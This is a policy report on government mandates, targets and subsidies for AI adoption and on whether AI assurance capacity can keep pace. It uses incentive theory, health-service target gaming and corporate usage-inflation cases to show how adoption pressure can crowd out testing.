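# Government mandates and subsidies for AI adoption, and whether safety checks keep pace

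## What counts as an adoption mandate, and what is AI assurance?

An AI adoption mandate is an order for a public body or firm to use artificial intelligence (AI), often with a deadline or a percentage target. For years most governments let their agencies decide whether to try AI. Since about 2025 several have told agencies to use it, set targets for its use across whole economies, or paid firms to install it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: AI can cut routine paperwork, help officials work through large datasets and stretch limited staff. It adds that deploying a model does not guarantee these benefits, which depend on the data, on how the system performs in actual use, and on whether officials can review its output and correct wrong decisions.

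AI assurance is the work of checking whether those conditions hold. It produces evidence that a system is safe and fit for a given use, through testing, assessment, audit and monitoring. A government can set the pace of adoption by decree, but the pace of assurance depends on how many people can do the work and how long each task takes, so the two can proceed at different speeds.

### Five kinds of pressure

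People use "mandate" for anything from a law to a minister's speech. This report distinguishes five instruments because they differ in who bears the consequences of refusing to adopt AI.

- A binding order makes refusal a breach of duty. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release.
- A percentage target names a level of use and a date. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input at each step.)
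- Performance grading puts the cost on the individual official. The United Arab Emirates has said it will judge officials partly on how fast they adopt AI.
- A purchasing preference or quota steers what the state buys. South Korea amended its AI framework law at the end of 2025 so that public bodies must consider AI products first when they procure.
- A subsidy or tax relief pays the adopter, who can still walk away. Singapore has committed S$150 million to its Enterprise Compute Initiative, which helps firms get AI tools and computing power from cloud providers.

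An adoption target is a stated level of AI use that a government measures and reports but does not always make legally binding. A subsidy condition is something a recipient must do, or avoid doing, to receive or keep public money. Real programmes combine these instruments, and an instrument's legal form is a poor guide to its force. As Prabhakar and colleagues point out, a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to determine how it works, while voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than any law yet carry no penalty. A target with no legal standing may still put strong pressure on an official whose promotion depends on meeting it.

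Permission to use AI does not count as a mandate, and neither does adoption by staff on their own initiative, which is common.

### What assurance consists of

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. For a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit, measuring means finding out how often it gets eligibility wrong. Evaluating means deciding whether that error rate is tolerable, given that people may lose their rent money when it makes a mistake. Communicating means reporting the result to whoever decides on the launch, and perhaps to the public.

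Partnership on AI (2026) distinguishes internal assurance, which developers and deployers do themselves, from external assurance, which outside professionals do under contract. From here on, independent evaluation means testing or review by people who neither built the system nor are responsible for deploying it. Pre-deployment testing means testing a system on its intended task before it affects real people or operations.

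The table sets out the main forms. Most of the definitions follow the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

| Form | What it can show | What it cannot show | Who usually performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment: a written analysis of whom a system could harm, how, and what the agency will do about it | Foreseeable harms, and a plan for each | Whether the system behaves as the form describes | Staff of the deploying agency, with legal and privacy colleagues |
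| Performance testing | How often the system meets a numerical standard on the test cases | Behaviour on cases unlike the test cases | Developer, deployer or testing firm |
| Red teaming: deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave | That a particular failure is possible | That no other failure exists | Specialists, in-house or hired |
| Bias audit | Unfair differences in the input data or the results | Whether the decisions are accurate or lawful in other respects | Deployer or outside auditor |
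| Compliance audit | Whether an organisation followed the law and its own policies | Whether following them makes the system safe | Internal auditors, outside auditors, regulators |
| Conformity assessment and certification | That a product met a stated standard when assessed | Anything the standard omits, and any later version | For certification, an independent body |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated requirement | Whether it was the right requirement | Specialist engineers |
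| Monitoring and impact evaluation | What happened in live use | Anything early enough to prevent the first harm | Deployer or outside researchers |

The gaps in the third column explain why the UK government advises combining several techniques, with more of them for riskier uses. But the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, notes that identifying and assessing a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it. Whichever techniques are used, someone has to act on the findings, and that may mean delaying a launch.

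Impact assessment has the best published data on how long it takes. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs federal policy on AI in government, tested a draft assessment with 21 agencies between September and November 2024. An official first filled in three short sections. If every risk was rated low, an executive could sign the form and end the assessment there. Otherwise eight more sections followed, including a legal review. According to the DTA's *Context, data and rationale*, agencies reported 43 assessments, of which 22 stopped at the short form. Nearly 90 per cent of the 23 survey responses gave a completion time of five working days or less.

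None of the fourteen use cases that went beyond the short form finished the longer route within the three months, and none obtained its legal review. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* attributes this partly to legal teams usually needing at least several weeks to advise, and longer on complex matters. But the exercise was voluntary and staff put it aside for more urgent work, so the three months don't measure how long the work takes. The result is better read as a lower bound of days for a simple, low-risk tool and probably months for anything that needs lawyers. The exercise was still useful, since close to two-thirds of responses reported risks that existing processes would have missed, and 41 per cent reported a change to the project.

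The closest available timeline for hands-on testing of a finished application comes from Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the city-state's infocomm and media authority, launched a pilot in February 2025 and published the results on 29 May, less than four months later, according to its *AI Assurance Roundtable*. Certification is slower. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives no figure for AI but cites one from computer security, where certification under the international Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average. Monitoring lasts as long as the system is in use. Published durations for AI bias and compliance audits are hard to find, which makes it harder to plan a rollout around them.

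### Why a tested model is not a tested use

Most well-known AI tests examine general-purpose large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and sold for almost any use. An agency that deploys one almost always connects the model to agency records and writes instructions for it before caseworkers or citizens use it.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* identifies two things that change at that point, context and complexity. Context matters because the same test score, such as a rate of invented answers, could be acceptable for an internal helpdesk but dangerous in a clinic. Complexity matters because each added data source or process can introduce errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system finds the right record 95 per cent of the time, the model reads the record correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the software enters the answer in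 the right field 95 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), but a test of the model alone would show 95 per cent.

Agents, which are models that work through tools, make this worse because they can complete several steps and alter an outside system before any person looks at the result. The damage an agent can do depends on the permissions the agency gives it, which tests of the model alone don't cover. Accordingly, the US federal government applies the label "high-impact AI" based on how the output is used. The label covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

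Model tests can still rule out a use, although a good result is not enough to approve one. If a model readily leaks confidential text in the developer's own tests, an agency has good reason to reject it without building anything.

A similar problem arises when a model changes after testing, because a test is evidence about the version tested. Many agencies access AI through a vendor's online service, so the model can change while the agency's own software stays the same. The new version may be better on average but still fail at a task the old one handled, or phrase its answers in a way that the software receiving them misreads. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what changed. For example, the legal analysis may still hold even though the error rates need to be measured again.

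The Australian draft required agencies to reassess a use after a material change, such as a major change in scope or operation. No use case in the pilot changed enough to trigger the rule, so the pilot produced no evidence of what reassessment costs. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues for a fixed review every three or six months that must cover model updates. This proposal has not been trialled, but the three-month figure is useful for calculations.

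### Measuring "faster than assurance"

In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) call the underlying problem "speed asymmetry". An employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes, while a governance instrument takes months or years to develop and implement. They treat this gap as structural and do not measure it.

Measuring it requires three monthly counts. Let *A* be the number of systems that enter use and need an evaluation, *R* the number of already evaluated systems that fall due for a retest, and *C* the number of evaluations that the available staff can complete. Adoption runs faster than assurance when

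*A* + *R* > *C*.

Once evaluators have no slack left, the backlog (systems in use without a current evaluation) grows each month by the difference.

If an imaginary administration adds 30 systems a month and can evaluate 12, its backlog grows by 18 a month, ignoring retests. After a year, 216 of the 360 systems, or three in five, are unevaluated.

One could reply that most of those systems are trivial. A tool that tidies up meeting notes does not need the same evaluation as one used for child-protection referrals. If only 12 per cent of the systems needed full evaluation, that would be 3.6 a month, well within the capacity of a team that can evaluate 12.

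Retesting every three months adds to this demand. After *t* months the administration has 3.6*t* systems in the demanding category, and if it spreads the retests evenly it must repeat a third of them, or 1.2*t*, each month. Total monthly demand is then 3.6 + 1.2*t*, which passes the capacity of 12 after about seven months. If the team instead retests each system exactly three months after its last test, demand rises in steps, from 3.6 a month in the first quarter to 7.2 in the second, 10.8 in the third, and 14.4 from month ten, when it passes capacity. With the work spread evenly, demand would reach capacity at month 14 if systems were retested every six months, and at month 28 if they were retested yearly.

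The number of systems in use drives the result. After evaluating new systems, the team can do 8.4 more evaluations a month, enough to re-evaluate about 25 systems every three months. A team of fixed size can keep up with only a fixed number of systems, but a mandate keeps increasing the number in use.

The example assumes that arrivals and capacity stay constant, nobody retires a system, every system passes first time, and a retest takes as much work as the original test. The retest assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a team can reuse test cases it has already written, and agencies using the same product could share some of the results. Failed tests, however, would add work.

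Two further assumptions matter more. The first calculation depends on systems going live without waiting for evaluation. If agencies held each one back until an evaluator had cleared it, the 216 would be waiting in a queue, which would cause delays but leave no untested system affecting anyone. A deadline for adoption makes it harder to hold systems back. The triage calculation also depends on officials sorting systems correctly. In the Australian pilot, they rated 2 of 43 use cases (about 5 per cent) as high-risk, and the Digital Transformation Agency lists among the possible reasons that staff unfamiliar with AI marked riskier uses as low-risk. Where that happens, *A* is too low, and the backlog statistics leave out riskier systems that are still in use.

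### Who is there to do the evaluating

Governments publish very little about *C*. The Singapore pilot gives a rough idea of it for testing firms. It matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testers, so each firm handled about one application in just under four months. Practised firms should be quicker, since these were first attempts and involved a lot of learning. But human experts remain the constraint. The pilot's organisers found them essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development board. The work has continued since July 2025 as a standing scheme, which the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes as linking deployers with technical testers.

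Britain has the best figures on the private market. The UK government's roadmap counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, employing an estimated 12,500 people and worth about £1 billion in 2024. Third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part of that. Providers report trouble finding staff who know machine learning, law and standards, and clients often withhold information that assessors need. Customers struggle to tell good work from bad because none of the existing certificates is issued by a body accredited by the national accreditation service. In response, the government planned a consortium to build an AI assurance profession, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework. A year later, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that the consortium is in place under BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Professional certification is meant to follow the code and framework,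 so it will not add many evaluators soon.

Government testing bodies mostly examine frontier models, the most capable ones, leaving agencies to check their own uses of AI. The US centre for this work receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The US standards institute NIST did open a platform in July for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, Britain promised its AI Security Institute a further £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and it lost early access for 17 days that autumn after the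 White House asked developers to hold new models back (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

Developers' demand for outside evaluators is meanwhile rising. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes a search for trusted third parties in a field so small that evaluators and developers have staff and friends in common and, in one case, are linked by marriage. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the companies. The companies answer that the research community has always been close-knit and that people from leading laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. Both views can be right, and a rule excluding everyone with such ties would further shrink the supply of evaluators.

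In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies will probably recruit some of the same people a ministry would want to check its own systems. The agreement is voluntary. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

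## How do targets and subsidies change the decision to test first?

Even when evaluators are scarce, an untested system goes into use only if someone decides to launch it without waiting for the test. That person is usually a manager whose superiors see some parts of the work more clearly than others. They can easily track adoption by counting licences, users or launches, but testing is harder to see because its benefit is mostly that accidents don't happen. Economists and scholars of public administration studied jobs like this long before governments began ordering the use of AI.

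### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they could measure output and pay for it, because most jobs contain several tasks. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention from other tasks to whatever earns the bonus. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

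The simplest version of their model has two tasks, one that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot measure at all. The employer chooses a bonus *α* per unit of the measured task. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus is

*α* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and *k* is how much effort the employee takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. (In the original notation, *k* is a ratio of cost terms, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.) An inexact measure lowers the best bonus further, because the employer has to compensate a cautious employee for the risk of scoring low by chance.

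As an invented example, suppose adoption is measured and worth 4 per unit, while testing is unmeasured and worth 10 per unit. A ministry that considered only adoption would set the bonus at 4. If each unit of effort on adoption displaces 0.3 units of testing, the right bonus is 1. If it displaces 0.5 units, the right bonus is −1, meaning the ministry would do better to discourage adoption than to reward it.

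Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove an extreme case. Suppose a job is worthless unless the worker puts some effort into the unmeasured task, an hour on either task is equally tiring, and people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Then even a tiny bonus for the measured task leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured one, so the best contract pays a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and make homeowners miserable. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such a reward, probably because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

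The comparison applies fairly directly to AI. A deadline does little damage where buyers can check quality, but buyers of AI still struggle to do that. The extreme result, though, is too strong for most AI in government. An untested tool for tidying up meeting notes still has some value, and rewarding its adoption probably does very little harm. The concern is with uses where a missed fault would ruin the whole project's value.

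The mechanism also works without a cash bonus. In Australia's pilot of impact assessments, staff put the voluntary exercise aside for more urgent work, as the theory predicts for a task that nobody measures.

### Targets in the English health service

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied a government that pressed managers hard to meet a few targets. From 2001, England's health department gave each hospital, ambulance service and other public health organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, including a small set of key ones such as waiting times. The department published the results, and managers who did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, which allows a rough comparison.

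The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Some of the improvement was real, since the National Audit Office found that shorter emergency stays had also made patients more satisfied.

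But there was also a good deal of gaming. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the department was measuring emergency waits. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Official figures for 2004/05 showed 96 per cent of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, compared with 77 per cent in a survey of patients.

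The worst documented harm came from neglecting work that no target covered. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. Follow-up appointments are a fair parallel to monitoring an AI system after launch, because both catch deterioration without adding to the count of new cases.

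How ambulance services classified calls also mattered. The eight-minute target applied only to calls they classed as life-threatening, which made up anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of a service's emergency calls. An agency that decides which of its own AI systems are high-risk has similar discretion, so the systems that US agencies have reclassified are worth examining closely.

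In the studies that Bevan and Hood quote, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed their figures. These numbers are shaky because nobody audited the data systematically. The organisations being assessed supplied much of it, and evidence of gaming mostly surfaced by chance. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing an "audit hole" and note that a suspicious observer could think it deliberate, since ministers who want good figures have little reason to check them. They conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine.

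They also expect gaming to spread. Some managers admit failures and many others honestly do their best, but when colleagues who manipulate the numbers get the stars, honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A mandate that works tolerably in its first year may therefore work less well in its third.

### The official's choice in numbers

An invented example shows how little pressure can change the decision. An agency is ready to launch a system that has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. The fault would cause harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Testing catches 80 per cent of faults, so the test is worth 8. Running it costs 1, and delaying the system's benefits loses another 2. For the public as a whole, the test is clearly worth doing.

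The official who decides bears only part of the harm, through complaints and damage to their reputation. Suppose they bear half the harm and the full cost of the test and the delay. Testing then gains them 4 and costs them 3, so they test. The table adds a reward of 2, which could be a better grade or a place on a list of successful agencies. It also adds the option of a sham test, which costs 0.2, produces the paperwork and finds nothing.

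| Official's situation | Net gain from a genuine test | Net gain from a sham test | Net gain from no test | Best choice for the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears half the harm, no reward | 4 − 3 = 1 | −0.2 | 0 | Genuine test |
| Bears half the harm, reward for a deadline that a genuine test would miss | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 2 | No test |
| Bears half the harm, reward only for tested systems | 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0 | Genuine test |
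| Bears a tenth of the harm, reward only for tested systems | 0.8 − 3 + 2 = −0.2 | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0 | Sham test |

The deadline reward is enough to stop the test, even though it is worth only a quarter of the test's value to the public. Even an official who is neither careless nor cynical may skip the test, because they feel only half the harm but all of the cost of testing, which makes the decision close even without the reward.

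Let *s* be the share of the harm that the official bears. With no reward, they test when 8*s* is more than 3, or *s* is above 37.5 per cent. With the deadline reward, testing also means giving up the 2 they would have earned, so they test only when 8*s* is more than 5, or *s* is above 62.5 per cent. The mandate therefore stops officials whose share is between those two figures from testing.

If the deadline leaves enough time for the test, the official gets the reward whether or not they test first, and the threshold goes back to 37.5 per cent. A large reward with a realistic deadline can therefore do less damage than a small reward with an impossible one. A 30-day limit like the one in the Pentagon's order leaves time for a five-day form, but hardly for a legal review that takes several weeks.

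Paying the reward only for tested systems solves the deadline problem, but it makes faking worthwhile. An official who fakes the test collects the same reward as one who does it properly, so the size of the reward doesn't affect the choice between them. A genuine test is better than a sham when 8*s* − 3 is more than −0.2, which means a share above 35 per cent, whether the reward is 2 or 200.

Inspection can make a genuine test a better choice than a sham, but only if the reward is large enough. For an official who bears a tenth of the harm, a genuine test is not worth doing until the reward exceeds 2.2. If the reward is 4 and inspectors withhold it whenever they catch a sham, genuine testing becomes the better choice once they catch more than half of the shams.

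The official's share of the harm is therefore the most important number in the example, and it is probably low for many government systems. The people whom a benefits system wrongly rejects often have little power to complain. An adoption deadline also usually falls within a year or two, but a pattern of wrong rejections may take longer than that to become a scandal, and by then the official may have moved on. 毛 (2026), in *好的考核是导航仪不是紧箍咒*, a commentary on how China assesses its local officials, blames short assessment cycles for showpiece projects and for new officials who ignore the problems they inherit. 毛, a professor of public administration at Renmin University, is not writing about AI, but his account of the officials' reasoning applies here too. Officials produce whatever their superiors assess, so they will produce paper trails if their superiors assess those.

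These results depend on the numbers chosen. For example, if the official felt only half of the delay, the test would cost them 2, and the deadline reward would leave them indifferent between testing and skipping the test. If faults were much rarer or delay much costlier, skipping the test could be right for society too.

### What a subsidy changes

The same arithmetic applies to a firm that takes public money, but firms differ in how much of the harm they bear. A shop that buys stock-control software suffers nearly all of the loss if the software fails, so it will test even if that means missing the deadline for a subsidy worth 2. A letting agency that buys a tool for screening tenants bears far less, since most of the loss falls on the people it wrongly turns away. A subsidy scheme that treats the two firms alike will put much more pressure on the letting agency to skip testing.

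A subsidy with no deadline, which the firm receives whether or not it tests, does not change the firm's choice about testing. But it adds projects that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Suppose a firm bears half the harm from its project. A tested project costs the firm 3 for the test and the delay, plus 1 for its half of the harm that the test fails to prevent, so the firm goes ahead if the benefits exceed 4. A subsidy of 2 lowers that threshold to 2. The cost to society is 5, because it includes all of the remaining harm, which is 2. Every project that the subsidy adds therefore costs society more than it returns, unless other firms learn enough from it to make up the difference. Such learning is a common argument for subsidies, and it may be a good one. Still, each extra project needs an evaluator's time, so the subsidy lengthens the queue even if it leads no firm to skip the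 test.

### Inflated usage figures

Companies have also been setting targets for AI use, and their experience in 2025 and 2026 shows how staff respond. The most detailed evidence is in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which draws on every query that staff at a large medical-device company in China typed into its in-house AI assistant. The company opened the tool to about 5,000 non-production staff in March 2025, and only 14.8 per cent of them tried it in the first month. Management then ordered each person to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned staff the first time they missed the target and fined those who missed it repeatedly about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

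By the end of June, 59.1 per cent of staff had used the assistant at least once. But among those who used it in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Activity surged in the last days of each month. About 31 per cent of queries were either repeats of one the same employee had sent that month or unrelated to work.

In July headquarters halved the target without looking at the queries, after staff complained that meeting it took too much time. Some branches applied the change at once, others later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year, so the researchers could compare people under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per person per month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent,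 although that figure comes from only eight branches.

The comparison between branches is good evidence that a demanding target mostly produced worthless activity. The evidence that the mandate got people started is weaker, because the whole company received the order at once, but a jump from 14.8 to 46 per cent in a single month is hard to explain otherwise. Gong and colleagues did not study testing, but their findings are indirectly relevant because nearly a third of the activity behind an adoption figure can be padding, and the managers who set the target may never find out.

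Technology companies saw the same behaviour without fines. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* reports that Amazon wanted four in five of its developers to use AI every week. The company also tracked their use of tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers meter AI use. Staff responded by giving unnecessary jobs to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Amazon had told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked some 85,000 colleagues by token use. Gergely's *The Pulse* reports that developers at Microsoft and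 Salesforce also deliberately wasted tokens.

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in AI, so their staff may feel more pressure than staff at an average ministry. But these companies are also sophisticated employers with complete logs of what their staff do, and most ministries lack both the sophistication and the logs.

MeshClaw's agents carry out tasks in workplace software, so giving them pointless jobs is riskier than sending pointless queries to a chatbot, which mostly wastes money. Each unnecessary job adds a chance of error without any benefit.

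In a September 2026 memo, Meta executives told engineers that the company would no longer judge them by token use or adoption dashboards, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, which cites the news site The Information. Managers are to look at the quality, speed and difficulty of the work instead. AI agents were by then assisting with 93 per cent of code changes, so Meta had little left to gain from measuring adoption.

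Staff can still game a system that judges results if they report those results themselves. *打工人，开始“表演”AI提效* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), tells several workers' stories. One worker's employer, an online retailer, stopped ranking staff by AI usage in June and began asking for examples of time saved. The worker had AI transcribe a half-hour recording of the boss and described this as building a "structured workflow" for voice information. The company picked it as a model case. The worker also used AI to draft a notice about prices, only so the weekly report would mention AI. The draft contained invented figures, and a ten-minute job took half an hour.

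Surveys disagree about how common the pretence is. In one cited by the Huxiu article, in which the analytics company Visier took part, 48 per cent of 1,000 full-time US employees admitted exaggerating how often they used AI or how much they knew about it. However, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by the software firm WalkMe in which employees had largely stopped faking expertise. WalkMe's chief executive suspects they have become overconfident instead. Both companies sell software to employers and have an interest in the subject. Both findings could be right, because faking expertise is different from inflating a usage count.

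Much less is known about padding in government. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* points out that procurement records and official statements can be late and selective, and that they capture formal adoption better than daily use. It therefore proposes looking for traces of AI-assisted writing in public documents. In a pilot with ten streams of US and Chinese documents, four showed significant signs of such writing by 2026. The method covers only writing, but it does not depend on agencies' own reports. The English health service had no routine check of that kind.

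### Why suppliers may not fill the gap

An agency in a hurry might hope that the supplier has done the testing. The supplier has some reason to test, since a public failure is bad for business, but several pressures discourage it.

When a supplier starts by charging almost nothing, as in the US federal price deals, the purchase may need only a manager's signature, whereas a large contract normally goes through a competition in which bidders have to answer questions about quality. A low price also makes testing look expensive. A test that costs 1 adds little to the bill for a licence that costs 50, but it is most of the bill if the licence is free, even though the risk is the same. Once staff depend on the product, the agency is badly placed to demand test results when the price goes up. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a related finding by the economists Farrell and Shapiro that a contract clause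 fixing the price can be worse than no contract because it weakens the supplier's incentive to provide quality.

Competition adds pressure to release quickly. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analysed card payments by 174 million US consumers. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 per cent of paying customers were still subscribers a year later, and switching rose around major model releases. A company that holds a model back for another month of tests risks losing customers to a rival that does not. These customers are households on cheap monthly plans, and a government department under contract switches suppliers more slowly. But suppliers often sell agencies the same underlying models, so the consumer market probably affects when those models come out.

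Easy switching could also push suppliers to improve their products, because customers can leave bad ones. This works for faults that users notice, such as slow or obviously wrong answers. It does little when a system is slightly less accurate for one group of applicants, because no single user can see the difference.

Suppliers also have weak reasons to disclose the faults they know about. Suppose a known fault has an expected harm of 10, the contract is worth 6 to the supplier, and disclosing the fault would lose the sale half the time. Disclosure then costs the supplier 3 on average, while silence costs it 10 times its share of the harm, so the supplier does better by staying silent if it bears less than 30 per cent of the harm. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a multiple of the fees, so when the fees are close to zero, the liability is too. Suppliers have more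 reason to disclose if they want repeat business or if an outside tester might find the fault first. These incentives are weaker when the buyer has an adoption deadline, because the buyer then has its own reasons not to ask about faults.

### When a mandate also pays for testing

Supporters of mandates can reply that pushing adoption often makes testing possible rather than taking effort away from it. An agency with no AI programme has no AI testers either, and an order from the top may get it the budget, team and data access that tests require. Pressure can also break habits. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from DORA, a research programme on software teams, criticises usage leaderboards but acknowledges that they can fundamentally change how employees approach their work.

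The multitask theory covers the case where adoption and testing share the same foundations. More effort on adoption then makes testing easier, and *k* in the formula for the best bonus becomes negative. With the earlier values of 4 and 10, and 0.3 units of testing gained for each unit of adoption, the best bonus rises from 4 to 7. A mandate should then be stronger than the value of adoption alone would justify.

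Whether money is enough to get an official to test first depends on the deadline. In the worked example, an official who bears half the harm gains 4 from testing but loses a reward of 2 by missing the deadline. They will test if the mandate's budget cuts the cost of testing and delay from 3 to below 2, which a standing team with reusable test cases might achieve. An official who bears a tenth of the harm gains only 0.8 from testing, so they would not give up the reward even if testing were free. Money will get them to test only if it makes testing fast enough to meet the deadline and brings the cost to them below 0.8.

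This favours mandates that fund the testing team before the adoption deadline starts to run. The money also has to be set aside for testing, because a general AI budget will tend to go to whatever the ministry measures. The shortage of evaluators limits how much testing any budget can buy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and offer strong rewards only to the first. In an agency, this means that the testers' careers should not depend on adoption figures. They warn that some tasks cannot be separated; a factory worker, for example, can always trade care for speed. Testing and launching an AI system are easier to separate, but the split protects the public only if the official with the deadline cannot launch until the testers have finished.

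## What happens when officials are judged on how fast they adopt?

In 2026 two governments began to judge officials partly on how quickly they adopt AI. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants half of its federal government to run on AI agents and will assess ministers on how fast they reach that target. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told its AI office to rank projects by speed and impact. Judging officials on speed can draw effort away from testing. But both governments also ask for good results, so the effect depends on how they define adoption and whether anyone can hold back a launch.

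### The UAE's two-year deadline

On 23 April 2026 the UAE Cabinet announced that it would move half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Over that period the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in applying the new standards, and their understanding of AI.

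His post on X, quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, gives a slightly different list: "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". A minister could cite the mention of quality when asking for more time to test. But neither version defines quality or gives it a weight, and speed is much easier to compare across ministries.

The plan includes some caution. Ministries are to introduce agents in phases, and the wider rollout depends on continuous assessment of performance and impact. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a guide to digital projects that encourages feasibility studies and pilots. Sheikh Mohammed did not say whether ministers could slow down after a bad pilot without being rated lower.

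In May the Cabinet approved the first list of services to convert, in four groups: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its own minister or head. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each team must convert at least half of its services and operations, and also sets the targets and indicators for evaluating the change. Ministers therefore help choose the measures by which the government judges them. There is a case for this, since a ministry that issues permits knows better than the Cabinet which mistakes hurt people. But England's ambulance services had similar discretion over which calls counted towards their target, and they differed widely in how they used it.

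The same meeting launched a training programme for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new joiners. This could help with assurance as well as adoption, because trained staff are more likely to notice an agent's mistakes. Its five categories are leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and future trainers. None is specifically for evaluators, although the technical and specialist groups could include some. By November nine technology companies had agreed to support the training, according to Ata in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. Companies that sell AI know their products well but have little reason to teach customers when to reject them.

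### The first agents

The government launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* explains what each one does:

- The procurement agent helps purchasing teams and streamlines how they find suppliers.
- The tax auditing agent checks data and speeds up tax reviews.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the staff who answer the public.
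- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps engineers fix faults.

These tools are more modest than the April announcement suggested. Most of them help an employee who can still catch a mistake, which is a sensible way to begin. The tax agent probably poses the most risk to outsiders, because a false alarm could lead to an audit of a firm that did nothing wrong. A missed problem costs the state revenue. The agent could speed up audits while making more of either error, so turnaround time is a poor measure of whether it works.

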